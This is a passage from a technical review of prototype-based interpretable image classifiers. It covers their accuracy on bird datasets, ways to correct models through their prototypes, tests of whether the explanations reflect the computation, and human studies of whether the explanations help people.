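ProtoPNet also treats its classes as a flat list, so it can explain why an animal is a capuchin but not why it is a primate. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) arranged 15 ImageNet classes in a taxonomy and gave every branching point its own prototype layer. The model computes the probability of a capuchin by multiplying the probabilities that the image shows an animal, that the animal is a primate and that the primate is a capuchin.

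Each set of prototypes then has an easier task. The ambulance prototypes, for example, only have to distinguish ambulances from pickups and sports cars. One ambulance prototype responded to almost any writing, including writing on a wine bottle, but this may do no harm if an earlier layer has already ruled out bottles.

The taxonomy also helps with unfamiliar objects. The network was not trained on forklifts, but it classified one as a vehicle, with a wheel as the strongest evidence. A separate classifier, whose training included other vehicles from outside the 15 classes, gave a probability of about 76 per cent that the forklift was a new kind of vehicle. These separate classifiers use the network's class scores and have no prototypes of their own. They were right 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the 15 familiar classes, the network's accuracy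 was 82.6 per cent, against an average of 82.2 per cent for ordinary VGG-16 networks. But Hase and colleagues started from their best VGG-16, which reached 84.9 per cent, so adding the prototypes lowered its accuracy by about 2 points.

### New backbones and simpler training

By 2024, much of the work had moved to newer backbones and better training. ProtoPNeXt, the framework by Willard and colleagues that produced the 253-prototype model, combined cosine similarity with an automatic search for good training settings. ProtoViT adapted prototypes to vision transformers the same year. Each of its prototypes consists of several small vectors that match separate but neighbouring patches, so a prototype can change shape, as in Deformable ProtoPNet. ProtoViT reached 85.4 per cent accuracy on the bird images with DeiT-Small, a small transformer.

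Researchers have also looked for ways to get distinct prototypes without ProtoPNet's three training stages. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), Zhu, Fan and colleagues tried to avoid repetitive prototypes by clustering features from large pretrained vision models. In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues presented PCMNet (2026). They first trained a network to find parts of any size, such as a car's headlights, then clustered the features of each part within each class and used the cluster centres as prototypes.

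PCMNet classified the bird images with 85.1 per cent accuracy, using a ResNet-50 backbone that continued to learn during training. However, its prototypes explain only part of the score, because the last layer also uses features from outside the discovered parts. These features can include details of the bird or the background.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training instead of learning them. Each species gets five coordinates in a 1,000-dimensional space, and each of its prototypes is a vector with a 1 in one of those coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The whole network, including the backbone, then learns in a single stage with only a classification loss.

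At every position in the image, the network applies a softmax across the 1,000 channels, so two prototypes can't both respond strongly to the same spot. The network then takes each channel's maximum over the image and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It predicts the species whose "anchor", the scaled average of its five prototypes, is closest to this vector. In a version with two species and two prototypes each, maxima of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) give a distance of 0.19 to the first anchor and 1.29 to the second. If only the first prototype responded, with maxima of (1, 0, 0, 0), the distance to the first anchor would be 0.77. An image is therefore closer to a species' anchor when it matches all of that species' prototypes than when it matches only one.

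OPAL's prototypes contain no information about birds until the backbone learns to map particular features to them. They are closer to labelled slots than to remembered cases. The explanation shows which part of the photograph filled each slot and which parts of other photographs filled it. Carretero and colleagues found that a slot usually picked out the same feature, such as the ears of Abyssinian cats.

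ProtoQuant starts with a classifier already trained for the task and keeps its backbone frozen. It divides the classifier's patch features into groups, each represented by a vector called a code. Training moves each code towards the features closest to it, so the code ends up near their average. ProtoQuant then replaces the classifier's last layer with a score sheet like PIP-Net's, based on how closely the patches match the codes. Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data, but an average of patch features may not match any real patch, and ProtoQuant has no projection step. Users see the training patches nearest to each code.

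Freezing the backbone cut the time per pass through the training data from 22 to 11.5 seconds, excluding the time needed to train the original classifier. It also made ProtoQuant practical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where it reached 77.9 per cent accuracy with ResNet-50, against 80.9 for the ordinary network.

### Prototypes from a finished classifier

Carretero and colleagues describe two methods that find prototypes in a trained classifier without changing its predictions. One, by Tan and colleagues, breaks down the last layer's weights into part-prototypes. The other, EPIC, recombines the last layer's channels with a learned, invertible transformation so each new channel responds to a more distinct visual feature.

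A small example shows why the predictions can stay the same. If a class score is z₁ + 2z₂, an image with the features z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1 has a score of 3 + 2 = 5. If the features are replaced with their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, and the weights are changed to 1.5 and −0.5, the score is still 6 − 1 = 5. The two formulas agree for every other image too.

This type of explanation avoids Rudin's main objection to post hoc methods, since its total always matches the model's score. But it is still post hoc, because the classifier doesn't need these prototypes to reach its answer. Many other transformations would give the same total but divide it differently. In the example, the largest contribution is 3 in one version and 6 in the other, and nothing in the classifier favors either. The method uses the version that produces the clearest pictures.

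ProtoQuant is different because it replaces the last layer. Its predictions depend on similarities to the codes, so its explanations are built into the new model. They don't explain the original classifier, which can give a different answer for the same photograph. Carretero and colleagues note that in any method with a frozen backbone, the prototypes can be no clearer than the features the backbone has already learned.

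### Accuracy on the birds in 2026

The table compares results on CUB-200-2011. All the backbones except ProtoQuant's were trained together with the prototypes for at least part of the process.

| Model | Backbone | Prototypes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 202 | 85.5 |
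| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 202 | 82.2 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 84.3 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 | 85.6 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny, frozen | 4,000 | 87.7 |
| ProtoQuant, pruned and retuned | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 10 per species | 86.1 |
| Ordinary network, trained like OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | None | 84.2 |
| Ordinary network in the ProtoQuant tests | ConvNeXt-Tiny | None | 88.4 |

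These figures are not a ranking of the designs, because ProtoPNet's come from photographs cropped to the bird and training methods vary widely. Backbones marked "iNaturalist" were pretrained on that collection, which prepares them for classifying birds better than ImageNet does. ProtoPool gained 5 points from a larger backbone with this pretraining, more than most changes to the prototypes have added.

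The last two rows are both ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny networks, but they differ by more than 4 points, so the comparison can depend heavily on the baseline. Carretero and colleagues reported that OPAL beat the unrestricted counterpart they trained, but it is almost 3 points behind the one that Janusz and colleagues used. With ResNet-50, the baselines differ even more. OPAL reached 80.8 per cent, against 72.6 for Carretero and colleagues' baseline and 84.5 for Janusz and colleagues'. In the OPAL experiments, the ordinary ConvNeXt-Base also did worse than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny, which suggests that the training settings didn't suit the ordinary networks. OPAL's fixed prototypes may make training easier, but these results don't show that prototypes make a well-trained network more accurate.

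ProtoQuant gives the fairest comparison because its baseline is strong. With 4,000 codes, it was 0.7 points less accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. It was about 2 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 and matched DeiT-Small at 86.9 per cent. In 2019, ProtoPNet trailed by up to 3.5 points on newer backbones. The accuracy gap between prototype networks and ordinary networks of the same size is therefore now small, and on some backbones it has disappeared.

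A model that is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network can still give long explanations, though. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most important codes for each species, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 67.2 per cent. Retuning the shortened model raised it to 86.1 per cent, which is 2.3 points below the ordinary network, or about 135 of the 5,794 test photographs.

Unrestricted networks given larger images are more accurate than any model in the table. Nauta and colleagues already cited one with 90.4 per cent accuracy when they introduced ProtoTree, and MetaFormer, a larger network from 2022, reached about 92 per cent. Someone who only wants the right species would still choose such a network.

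### Correcting a model through its prototypes

A user who sees that a network identifies catbirds by green leaves may want to correct the network. Deleting the leaf prototype is easy but can lower accuracy, and a network retrained on the same photographs may learn another leaf prototype.

ProtoPDebug, published by Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues in 2023, prevents this by storing the user's feedback and using it in further training. The user looks at the patches that activate each prototype and marks the prototype as acceptable or as something to forget. The network is then trained further with two extra loss terms, one penalizing prototypes that respond to a forbidden patch and the other rewarding them for responding to an approved one. The user checks the new prototypes, repeating the process if necessary. This takes one judgement per prototype, much less work than outlining the bird in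 every training photograph, but each round requires more training.

Donnelly and colleagues (2025) removed the wait with a method called Proto-RSet. Like Rudin's case for interpretable models, it relies on there being many models that fit the data about equally well. The method freezes the backbone and the prototypes and looks for all the settings of the last layer whose training loss is close to the lowest possible. Near the best weights ŵ, the loss is approximately:

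L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

The matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from ŵ. The acceptable weights form an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around ŵ. If the user wants to remove a prototype, the program searches the ellipsoid for a point where that prototype's weight is zero, or where it is large enough if the user wants to keep the prototype. Either search is fast enough for the user to try one change after another.

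Suppose two prototypes both show a catbird's black cap and have weights of 1. Because they are near duplicates, H has 0.2 on its diagonal and 0.18 off it. Setting only the first weight to zero would raise the loss by 0.1, but also raising the second weight to 1.9 would limit the increase to 0.019. If the allowed increase is 0.05, the user can remove the first prototype. If the two were unrelated and the off-diagonal entries of H were zero, changing the second weight couldn't make up for the removal, and the program would report that no acceptable model exists without the first prototype.

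Donnelly and colleagues tested this on a skin cancer classifier and on a bird classifier they had deliberately biased. The guarantee covers only the training loss, so a corrected model could still do worse on new photographs.

Other designs allow simpler edits. ProtoQuant lets users switch off a code without retraining the model. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents YoursProtoP, which starts from PIP-Net and lets users split a prototype that mixes different things, such as heads and wings.

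Removing a prototype doesn't necessarily remove the information it carried. Each feature vector also depends on pixels outside its own grid cell, so a catbird's wing prototype may respond partly to the leaves around the wing. With the backbone frozen, deleting the leaf prototype doesn't change the wing prototype's response. Leaves would no longer appear on the score sheet, but they could still affect the score. To check whether they do, the user would have to test the edited model on catbirds photographed against other backgrounds.

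## Whether the explanation matches the computation

When ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a woodpecker, its architecture guarantees that the similarity scores on the score sheet produced the prediction, because the last layer has no other input. A reader will probably also believe that the marked part of the photograph produced each score, and that this part resembles the prototype in a way a person would recognise, but the architecture guarantees neither. The backbone computes the scores, and nothing in ProtoPNet's training loss requires it to use only the marked pixels or to judge similarity as people do. Tests since 2020 have found failures of both kinds.

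### A bird's head matched to a stomach

For ProtoPNet's explanations to make sense, two image patches should get a high similarity score exactly when people see them as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, designed one experiment for each half of this condition.

To find patches that score high but look different, they took a correctly classified photograph and one of its strongest prototypes, such as a bird's head. They then searched for a slight change to the pixels that would make the prototype less similar to the head in the photograph and more similar to another part of the bird. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each pixel value a small step toward that goal and cuts back any change that exceeds a limit. They set the limit at 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. After 40 steps, the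 head prototype matched the bird's stomach even more closely than it had matched the head, and the network still named the right species.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tried this on 200 correctly classified test images per network. They counted an image as a success if they could move the best match of at least one of its five strongest prototypes to a different position.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Success rate of the noise (%) |
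|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately harmful noise to the training images, cut the success rate by about two thirds but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

The success rates somewhat overstate the problem, because an attack counted as successful if it moved one prototype out of five, even to a position right next to the old one. Noise of the same size also reduced the accuracy of both standard networks to zero when it was aimed at the predicted class, and ordinary image networks have the same weakness. But the experiment does show that two patches can be very close in the latent space without looking alike, and that someone could tamper with an explanation without changing the prediction. Hubert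 Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek found in 2025 that attackers can manipulate prototype networks more generally, so a built-in explanation isn't necessarily secure.

### A clue that the score sheet hides

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment used image compression, which, unlike carefully designed noise, is common in ordinary images. They picked half of the 200 bird species at random and compressed the training images for those species to 20 per cent JPEG quality, which leaves traces that people barely notice.

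They then compared compressed and original versions of test photographs of these species. ProtoPNet found strong, sensible matches in the compressed version, but similarity to the same prototypes dropped sharply in the original, although the two pictures looked alike. The scores fell by different proportions, so the highest-scoring prototypes often changed too.

| Test accuracy (%) | Same species compressed as in training | No compression |
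|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, half of the species compressed | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34, half of the species compressed | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19, half of the species compressed | 81.1 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-18, random compression | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34, random compression | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19, random compression | 74.6 | 76.3 |

In the first three rows, the networks had learned to use compression as a clue, since it rules out half of the species. If they were equally accurate on both halves when the clue was present, then without it the two ResNet versions recognised only about one in ten photographs of the species whose training images had been compressed.

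The score sheet does not show this. Its arithmetic is correct, and it shows a bird's head next to a similar head, so a reader would conclude that the network had recognised the head. Hoffmann and colleagues were more worried about medical images, where people can't easily tell that a match makes no sense. If most of the cancer images came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a network could learn the difference between the scanners and still display plausible patches of tissue.

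The last three rows show the effect of giving every training image, whatever its species, a 50 per cent chance of compression. This remedy made the scores much steadier, though they still varied. Accuracy on ordinary photographs ranged from 1.9 points below standard training to 0.6 points above it. The remedy takes far less computation than adversarial training, but it works only for clues the designers already know about.

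### Colour, shape or texture

A match can also look sensible for the wrong reason. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, trained a ProtoPNet on the birds and measured which visual characteristics its prototypes responded to. They made five altered versions of every photograph:

- For contrast, they blended each pixel with the image's average grey.
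- For saturation, they blended the image with a greyscale copy.
- For hue, they shifted all the colours.
- For shape, they bent the image along sine waves.
- For texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a noise filter.

The importance of a characteristic is how much the similarity score falls when the image loses it. If a patch scores 5.0 against a prototype and 3.2 after the colours shift, hue has an importance of 1.8 for that match. A stronger alteration would cause a larger fall, so Nauta and colleagues adjusted all five alterations until each moved the images by the same average distance in the latent space.

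A prototype's overall importance score is the average of its scores across the training images, weighted by how well each image matches the prototype. Suppose one image has a similarity of 6 and loses 2 points when its hue changes, while another has a similarity of 0.5 and loses nothing. The plain average is 1, but the weighted average is (2 × 6 + 0 × 0.5)/6.5, or 1.85. The weighting is needed because most photographs don't contain the prototype at all, so changing their colours doesn't show how much the prototype depends on hue.

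Some of the results contradicted what the pictures suggested. One prototype showed red webbed feet, but its score depended mainly on hue and hardly on shape. The best-matching photographs of other species showed red feet, webbed or not. Another prototype showed a red eye but also matched black-eyed birds, because it responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked nearly the same to a person, yet one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Across all 2,000 prototypes, the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely, while contrast and saturation usually mattered little.

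The five scores are not fully separate, because smoothing away texture can also blur shape. Nauta and colleagues reported that scores from the training and test images did not differ significantly, but the p-values they gave, far below 0.001, would normally indicate a significant difference. Their photographs are better evidence, because anyone can see that the eyes in the best matches for the "red eye" are black.

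### Why the rectangle can be in the wrong place

ProtoPNet marks the matching part of a photograph by enlarging its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image. This assumes that each cell of the map describes the pixels at the same position in the photograph, but in a deep network a cell can depend on many pixels outside that position.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect its value. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters, each unit depends on a square 3 pixels wide. After two layers the square is 5 pixels wide, because the second filter combines three neighbouring squares in each direction. The receptive field grows faster each time the network reduces the resolution. Once the network has reduced a 224-pixel-wide image to a 7 × 7 grid, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so each further 3 × 3 layer widens the receptive field by 64 pixels.

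Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that most backbones in earlier part-prototype networks had an average receptive field of 100 per cent of the image. The smallest, VGG-19's, was about 70 per cent. An explanation that shows a rectangle around 5 per cent of the pixels therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the score.

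They also pointed out that the drawing procedure does not account for how the network works. If a designer swapped the rows and columns of the grid just before the prototype layer, no prediction would change, because ProtoPNet keeps only the largest value in each similarity map. But a match in the top right corner of the image would appear in the bottom left corner of the map, and the program would draw the rectangle there. The rectangle plays no part in the classification, just as the decoder played none in Li and colleagues' network. Enlarging the map also turns 49 numbers into a smooth picture of 50,176 pixels, which makes the evidence look much more detailed than it is.

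Real backbones don't shuffle the grid, and some of the pixels in a receptive field matter much more than others. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues blacked out the most influential pixels in the source photographs of ProtoPNet's prototypes. With a ResNet-50 backbone, removing less than 2 per cent of the image eliminated, on average, 80 per cent of the similarity. With VGG-19 it took about 7 per cent. A network that can use the whole image may therefore rely mostly on a small part of it, but the rectangle still has to be around that part.

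### Altering the pixels outside the rectangle

If the marked region alone produced the score, changing the rest of the photograph would not affect it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They defined spatial misalignment as the largest change in similarity that any alteration outside the marked region can cause. Trying every alteration is impossible, so they used projected gradient descent to search for a damaging one. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the strongest prototype, left its marked rectangle untouched and changed the other pixels to reduce the prototype's score.

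They also trained improved versions of four networks. During training, each photograph passes through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the marked region hidden. An extra loss term penalizes any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The table shows the best version of each design. TesNet, a design from 2021, projects patches onto prototype vectors instead of measuring distances.

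| | Fall in similarity (%) | Accuracy before alteration (%) | Accuracy after alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, improved | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, improved | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, improved | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, improved | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |

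The similarity score of ProtoPNet's strongest prototype fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside its rectangle had changed. These percentages are hard to compare between designs because each design converts distances into similarities differently. For example, ProtoTree's similarity fell by only 6.5 per cent, but its accuracy fell by 12 points, the largest drop of the four designs.

These results come from deliberately harmful changes, and an ordinary change of background would probably matter less. The improved networks are encouraging because they lose no accuracy on unaltered photographs. For TesNet, covering random rectangles was enough by itself. For ProtoPNet, it reduced the fall in similarity from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raised accuracy to 78.6 per cent. The second pass through the network adds about 40 per cent to training time. ProtoPool improved least, and Sacha and colleagues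 suggested that this may be because its similarity score subtracts a prototype's average over the image.

### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Another approach leaves the network alone and draws a better picture. Prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP, starts with a similarity score and works backwards through the layers to the pixels. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, adapted it from a general method for explaining neural networks. At each step, a unit j divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

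Rᵢ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i and zⱼ is the unit's total. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a total of 4, and the unit has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. Unlike an enlarged map, the result depends on the network's weights.

In one example, a ProtoPNet was trained on photographs of horses, many of which carried a photographer's watermark. ProtoPNet's own picture of one horse prototype highlighted the lower left corner, which contained both grass and the watermark. The PRP picture put most of the relevance on the watermark. Gautam and colleagues found traces of such artefacts in most of the class's prototypes, so they recommended removing the affected images from the training data rather than deleting the one prototype. They used the PRP pictures to find those images.

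Xu-Darme and colleagues compared PRP with the enlarged maps by deleting pixels. They ranked the pixels of an image by importance according to each method, blacked out up to 2 per cent of the image in that order, and recorded how much of the original similarity remained. A better method finds pixels whose removal lowers the score more. These are the averages for test photographs with a ResNet-50 backbone:

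| Similarity remaining (%) | Enlarged map | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 71 | 61 | 93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88 | 68 | 94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95 | 65 | 98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91 | 71 | 97 |

For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. The difference was smallest for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because those photographs were cropped to the bird, so even an inaccurate map would be likely to highlight part of it.

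The way prototypes are visualized also changes what a user would believe about the network. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. In the enlarged maps, 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show background, but only 0.5 per cent did with PRP. Some of the sky and leaves in ProtoTree's published explanations may therefore be visualization errors rather than signs that the tree relies on background. The threshold is lenient, since a patch that is 90 per cent leaves would still count as bird. Some background use is also real, since with a VGG-19 backbone, 10 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed background even with PRP, compared with 15.4 per cent in the enlarged maps.

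An inaccurate picture can hide a real bias, as with the watermark, or suggest one that doesn't exist. PRP reduces both risks, but it is a post hoc method, and its picture can also be incomplete. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) added noise outside the regions that PRP had marked, and the similarity maps still changed, more for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool than for PIP-Net.

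### Limiting what a prototype can see

Carmichael and colleagues proposed a structural solution called PixPNet. They restrict the backbone so that each grid cell has a small receptive field, and they calculate that field exactly. The program then marks all and only the pixels that could have affected the match. This makes the location as much a part of the model as the score sheet. They report accuracy competitive with other part-prototype networks. With such small fields, however, a prototype can't use the rest of the bird to interpret an ambiguous patch.

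Even when a picture shows the correct location, the match may not make sense to a person. For this reason, Xu-Darme and colleagues argued that distance in a latent space is not enough to make a network self-explanatory, even if every picture is accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues were more moderate and called for caution, since the explanations usually did make sense. The disagreement is partly about how reliable explanations need to be. A researcher debugging a bird classifier can tolerate a few misleading matches, but a doctor relying on one explanation for one patient needs to know that this match isn't misleading.

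### How many similarities guarantee a prediction

An explanation can also mislead by being too short. The ProtoPNet paper shows only the three strongest prototypes for the red-bellied woodpecker, and those three may not have been enough to decide the species. Abductive latent explanations, a method from 2025, list enough similarities to ensure that no other class could win, whatever the unlisted values are. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to designs that don't use Euclidean distance and measures how long the lists become.

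The simplest version lists the highest similarities first. Suppose two species have three prototypes each, all with a weight of 1. The similarities are 6, 4 and 1 for species A and 3, 2 and 1 for species B. Once 6 and 4 are listed, every other similarity must be between 0 and 4. A's score is at least 10, but B's could be as high as 12. The next entry is B's 3, after which no unlisted similarity can exceed 3. B's score can now be at most 9, so A is certain to win. The complete explanation has three entries, one of them from the losing species.

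By this standard, the three printed rows for the woodpecker are far from enough. They add up to 16.9 points, and the lowest similarity among them is 3.89. A reader who knows only that no other prototype scored above 3.89 can't rule out that another species has ten prototypes at 3.89, for a total of almost 39 points.

Soria and colleagues trained five designs on the bird photographs. The Gaussian version of ProtoPNet replaces each prototype vector with a probability distribution.

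| Design | Accuracy (%) | Average number of prototypes in the list |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 |

ProtoPNet needs a list of about 300 prototypes, 30 times the ten it assigns to a species. PIP-Net's lists are the shortest because it has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero, so few unlisted prototypes could change the result. But even PIP-Net needed more than 100 prototypes on average for photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Some photographs also need far longer lists than others. For PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian network, the standard deviation of list length is about twice the mean or more.

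Another version of the method uses geometry to narrow down the unlisted similarities. If a patch is at a distance of 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at a distance of 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. ProtoPNet's lists for the birds averaged 1,950 pairs of a patch and a prototype. A tighter calculation, based on where spheres around several prototypes intersect, reduced this to 1,349 pairs but took about 41 minutes per photograph. Nobody would read either list, but a program could use one to check a prediction.

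The guarantee has to cover every combination of unlisted values within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce, so these numbers don't show that ProtoPNet used 314 prototypes to recognise each bird. A much shorter list might be enough for nearly all real images, but it would not guarantee the result. The guarantee also covers only the step from similarities to species, so a list can be complete even if every match on it looks absurd.

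### Consistency, stability and 22 metrics

Most of these tests examine one weakness at a time, which makes it hard to compare designs. In 2023 Qihan Huang and colleagues proposed two scores for comparing them. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different photographs. Stability measures whether it still matches that part after someone adds slight noise. A prototype that matches the beak in every photograph is consistent, and it is also stable if noise doesn't move the match to another part, such as the wing.

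Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 metrics, 13 of them new, including a version of the consistency score. They gave all three networks the same ResNet-50 backbone and 7 × 7 grid, and used four data sets: the birds, the cars, a set of animals whose backgrounds differ between training and test images, and a set in which the network has to name an animal's attributes. These are some of the results for the birds:

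| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Prototypes in the model | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes active in one photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Negative weights per positive weight | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity to the photograph is more than a tenth of the highest similarity any prototype reaches. On average, two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes were active. Most of them belong to species other than the predicted one and add little to its score, but they show how weakly the network separates a match from a non-match.

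PIP-Net also did best when Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, colour and sharpness of the images. Its matches stayed in place and its similarity scores changed least. This was expected, because PIP-Net is trained to assign the same prototype to two altered copies of a patch. The result is still useful, because the compression experiment showed what can happen without such training.

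Consistency was low for all three designs, though slightly better for PIP-Net. A prototype might seem to show a beak in one photograph but cover several parts across the test set. PIP-Net did much better in its original test, but that test used a finer grid and only the ten clearest patches for each prototype, whereas a user will also see weaker matches.

The comparison also casts doubt on ProtoPNet's pruning step, which is supposed to remove background prototypes. Pruning deleted about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by 1 point, but the remaining prototypes overlapped the background almost as much as before. Even so, ProtoPNet's prototypes covered less background than those of the other two designs. Schlinge and colleagues attributed this to the other two sharing prototypes between species, since many species have the same sky or leaves behind them.

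The networks in this comparison were mostly 5 to 10 points less accurate than in their original papers, so better training might change some of the results. The consistency and background scores also depend on PRP pictures, which were least complete for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. A low score can therefore mean either that a prototype responds to several body parts, or that it responds to one part but the picture marks the wrong place.

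## Whether people are helped, in experiments and in medicine

An explanation can describe a network's computation correctly and still be of no use to the person who reads it. Testing whether an explanation helps requires experiments with people, and the results depend on what the experiments measure. Participants who can work out from the explanation which species the network predicted are able to follow the explanation. A doctor also needs to notice when the network is wrong, which is harder. The most direct test compares how well people do a task with and without the explanation. Many studies also ask participants how much they trust or understand the model.

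These measures can disagree. Someone may follow every step that led a network to misidentify a bird and still accept the answer. Extra trust helps only if it goes to correct predictions, and people's opinions of a method are a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it. In the 2014 recipe study, participants did better with prototypes but did not prefer them.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

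Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. (Sunnie Kim, the lead author, is not the Kim of the Bayesian Case Model.) They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. For comparison, they also tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, which explain a prediction with a heatmap of the important image regions. Grad-CAM produces its heatmap post hoc, while BagNet's is built in because the network adds up evidence from small regions. In the bird studies, Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

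In one task, each participant saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

With all four methods, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet's explanations helped them most in telling right predictions from wrong ones, but not enough to be relied on. Suppose a network classifies 80 per cent of photographs correctly and a user accepts its predictions at the rates in the first row. About 85 per cent of the accepted predictions would be correct, but so would 70 per cent of the rejected ones, so a user who overruled the network whenever its explanation seemed weak would usually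 be overruling a correct answer.

Kim and colleagues attributed the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias and concluded that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The first part of the table doesn't establish that the explanations created this trust, because no group judged predictions without them. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden. People might accept most answers from a computer even without an explanation.

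The main task avoided this problem by showing four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and asking which was correct. Guessing would give 25 per cent. On photographs that the network had classified correctly, participants chose the right answer 71.2 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, 45.6 per cent with BagNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree. On photographs that the network had misclassified, the score with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. The prototype networks were not tested on these photographs.

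ProtoTree's low score was measured with a simplified version of its explanation. Pilot participants found the full tree overwhelming, so the program showed the network's decisions up to the last two branching points, and participants made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether each prototype was present. They understood how a tree works, since they answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple example correctly. They probably struggled to tell what counted as a match.

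Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no relation to the network's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06. Kim and colleagues reported a gap for ProtoPNet too, but that result is less clear. A negative correlation would indicate agreement in this case, apparently because they numbered the network's matches from the closest down. They found correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, with p-values that correspond to only ten data points each. With so few, even a correlation of −0.6 would not be statistically significant, so people's ratings may still agree moderately with ProtoPNet's ranking.

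Despite their scores, participants valued the explanations. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning their scores.

### Following the score sheet

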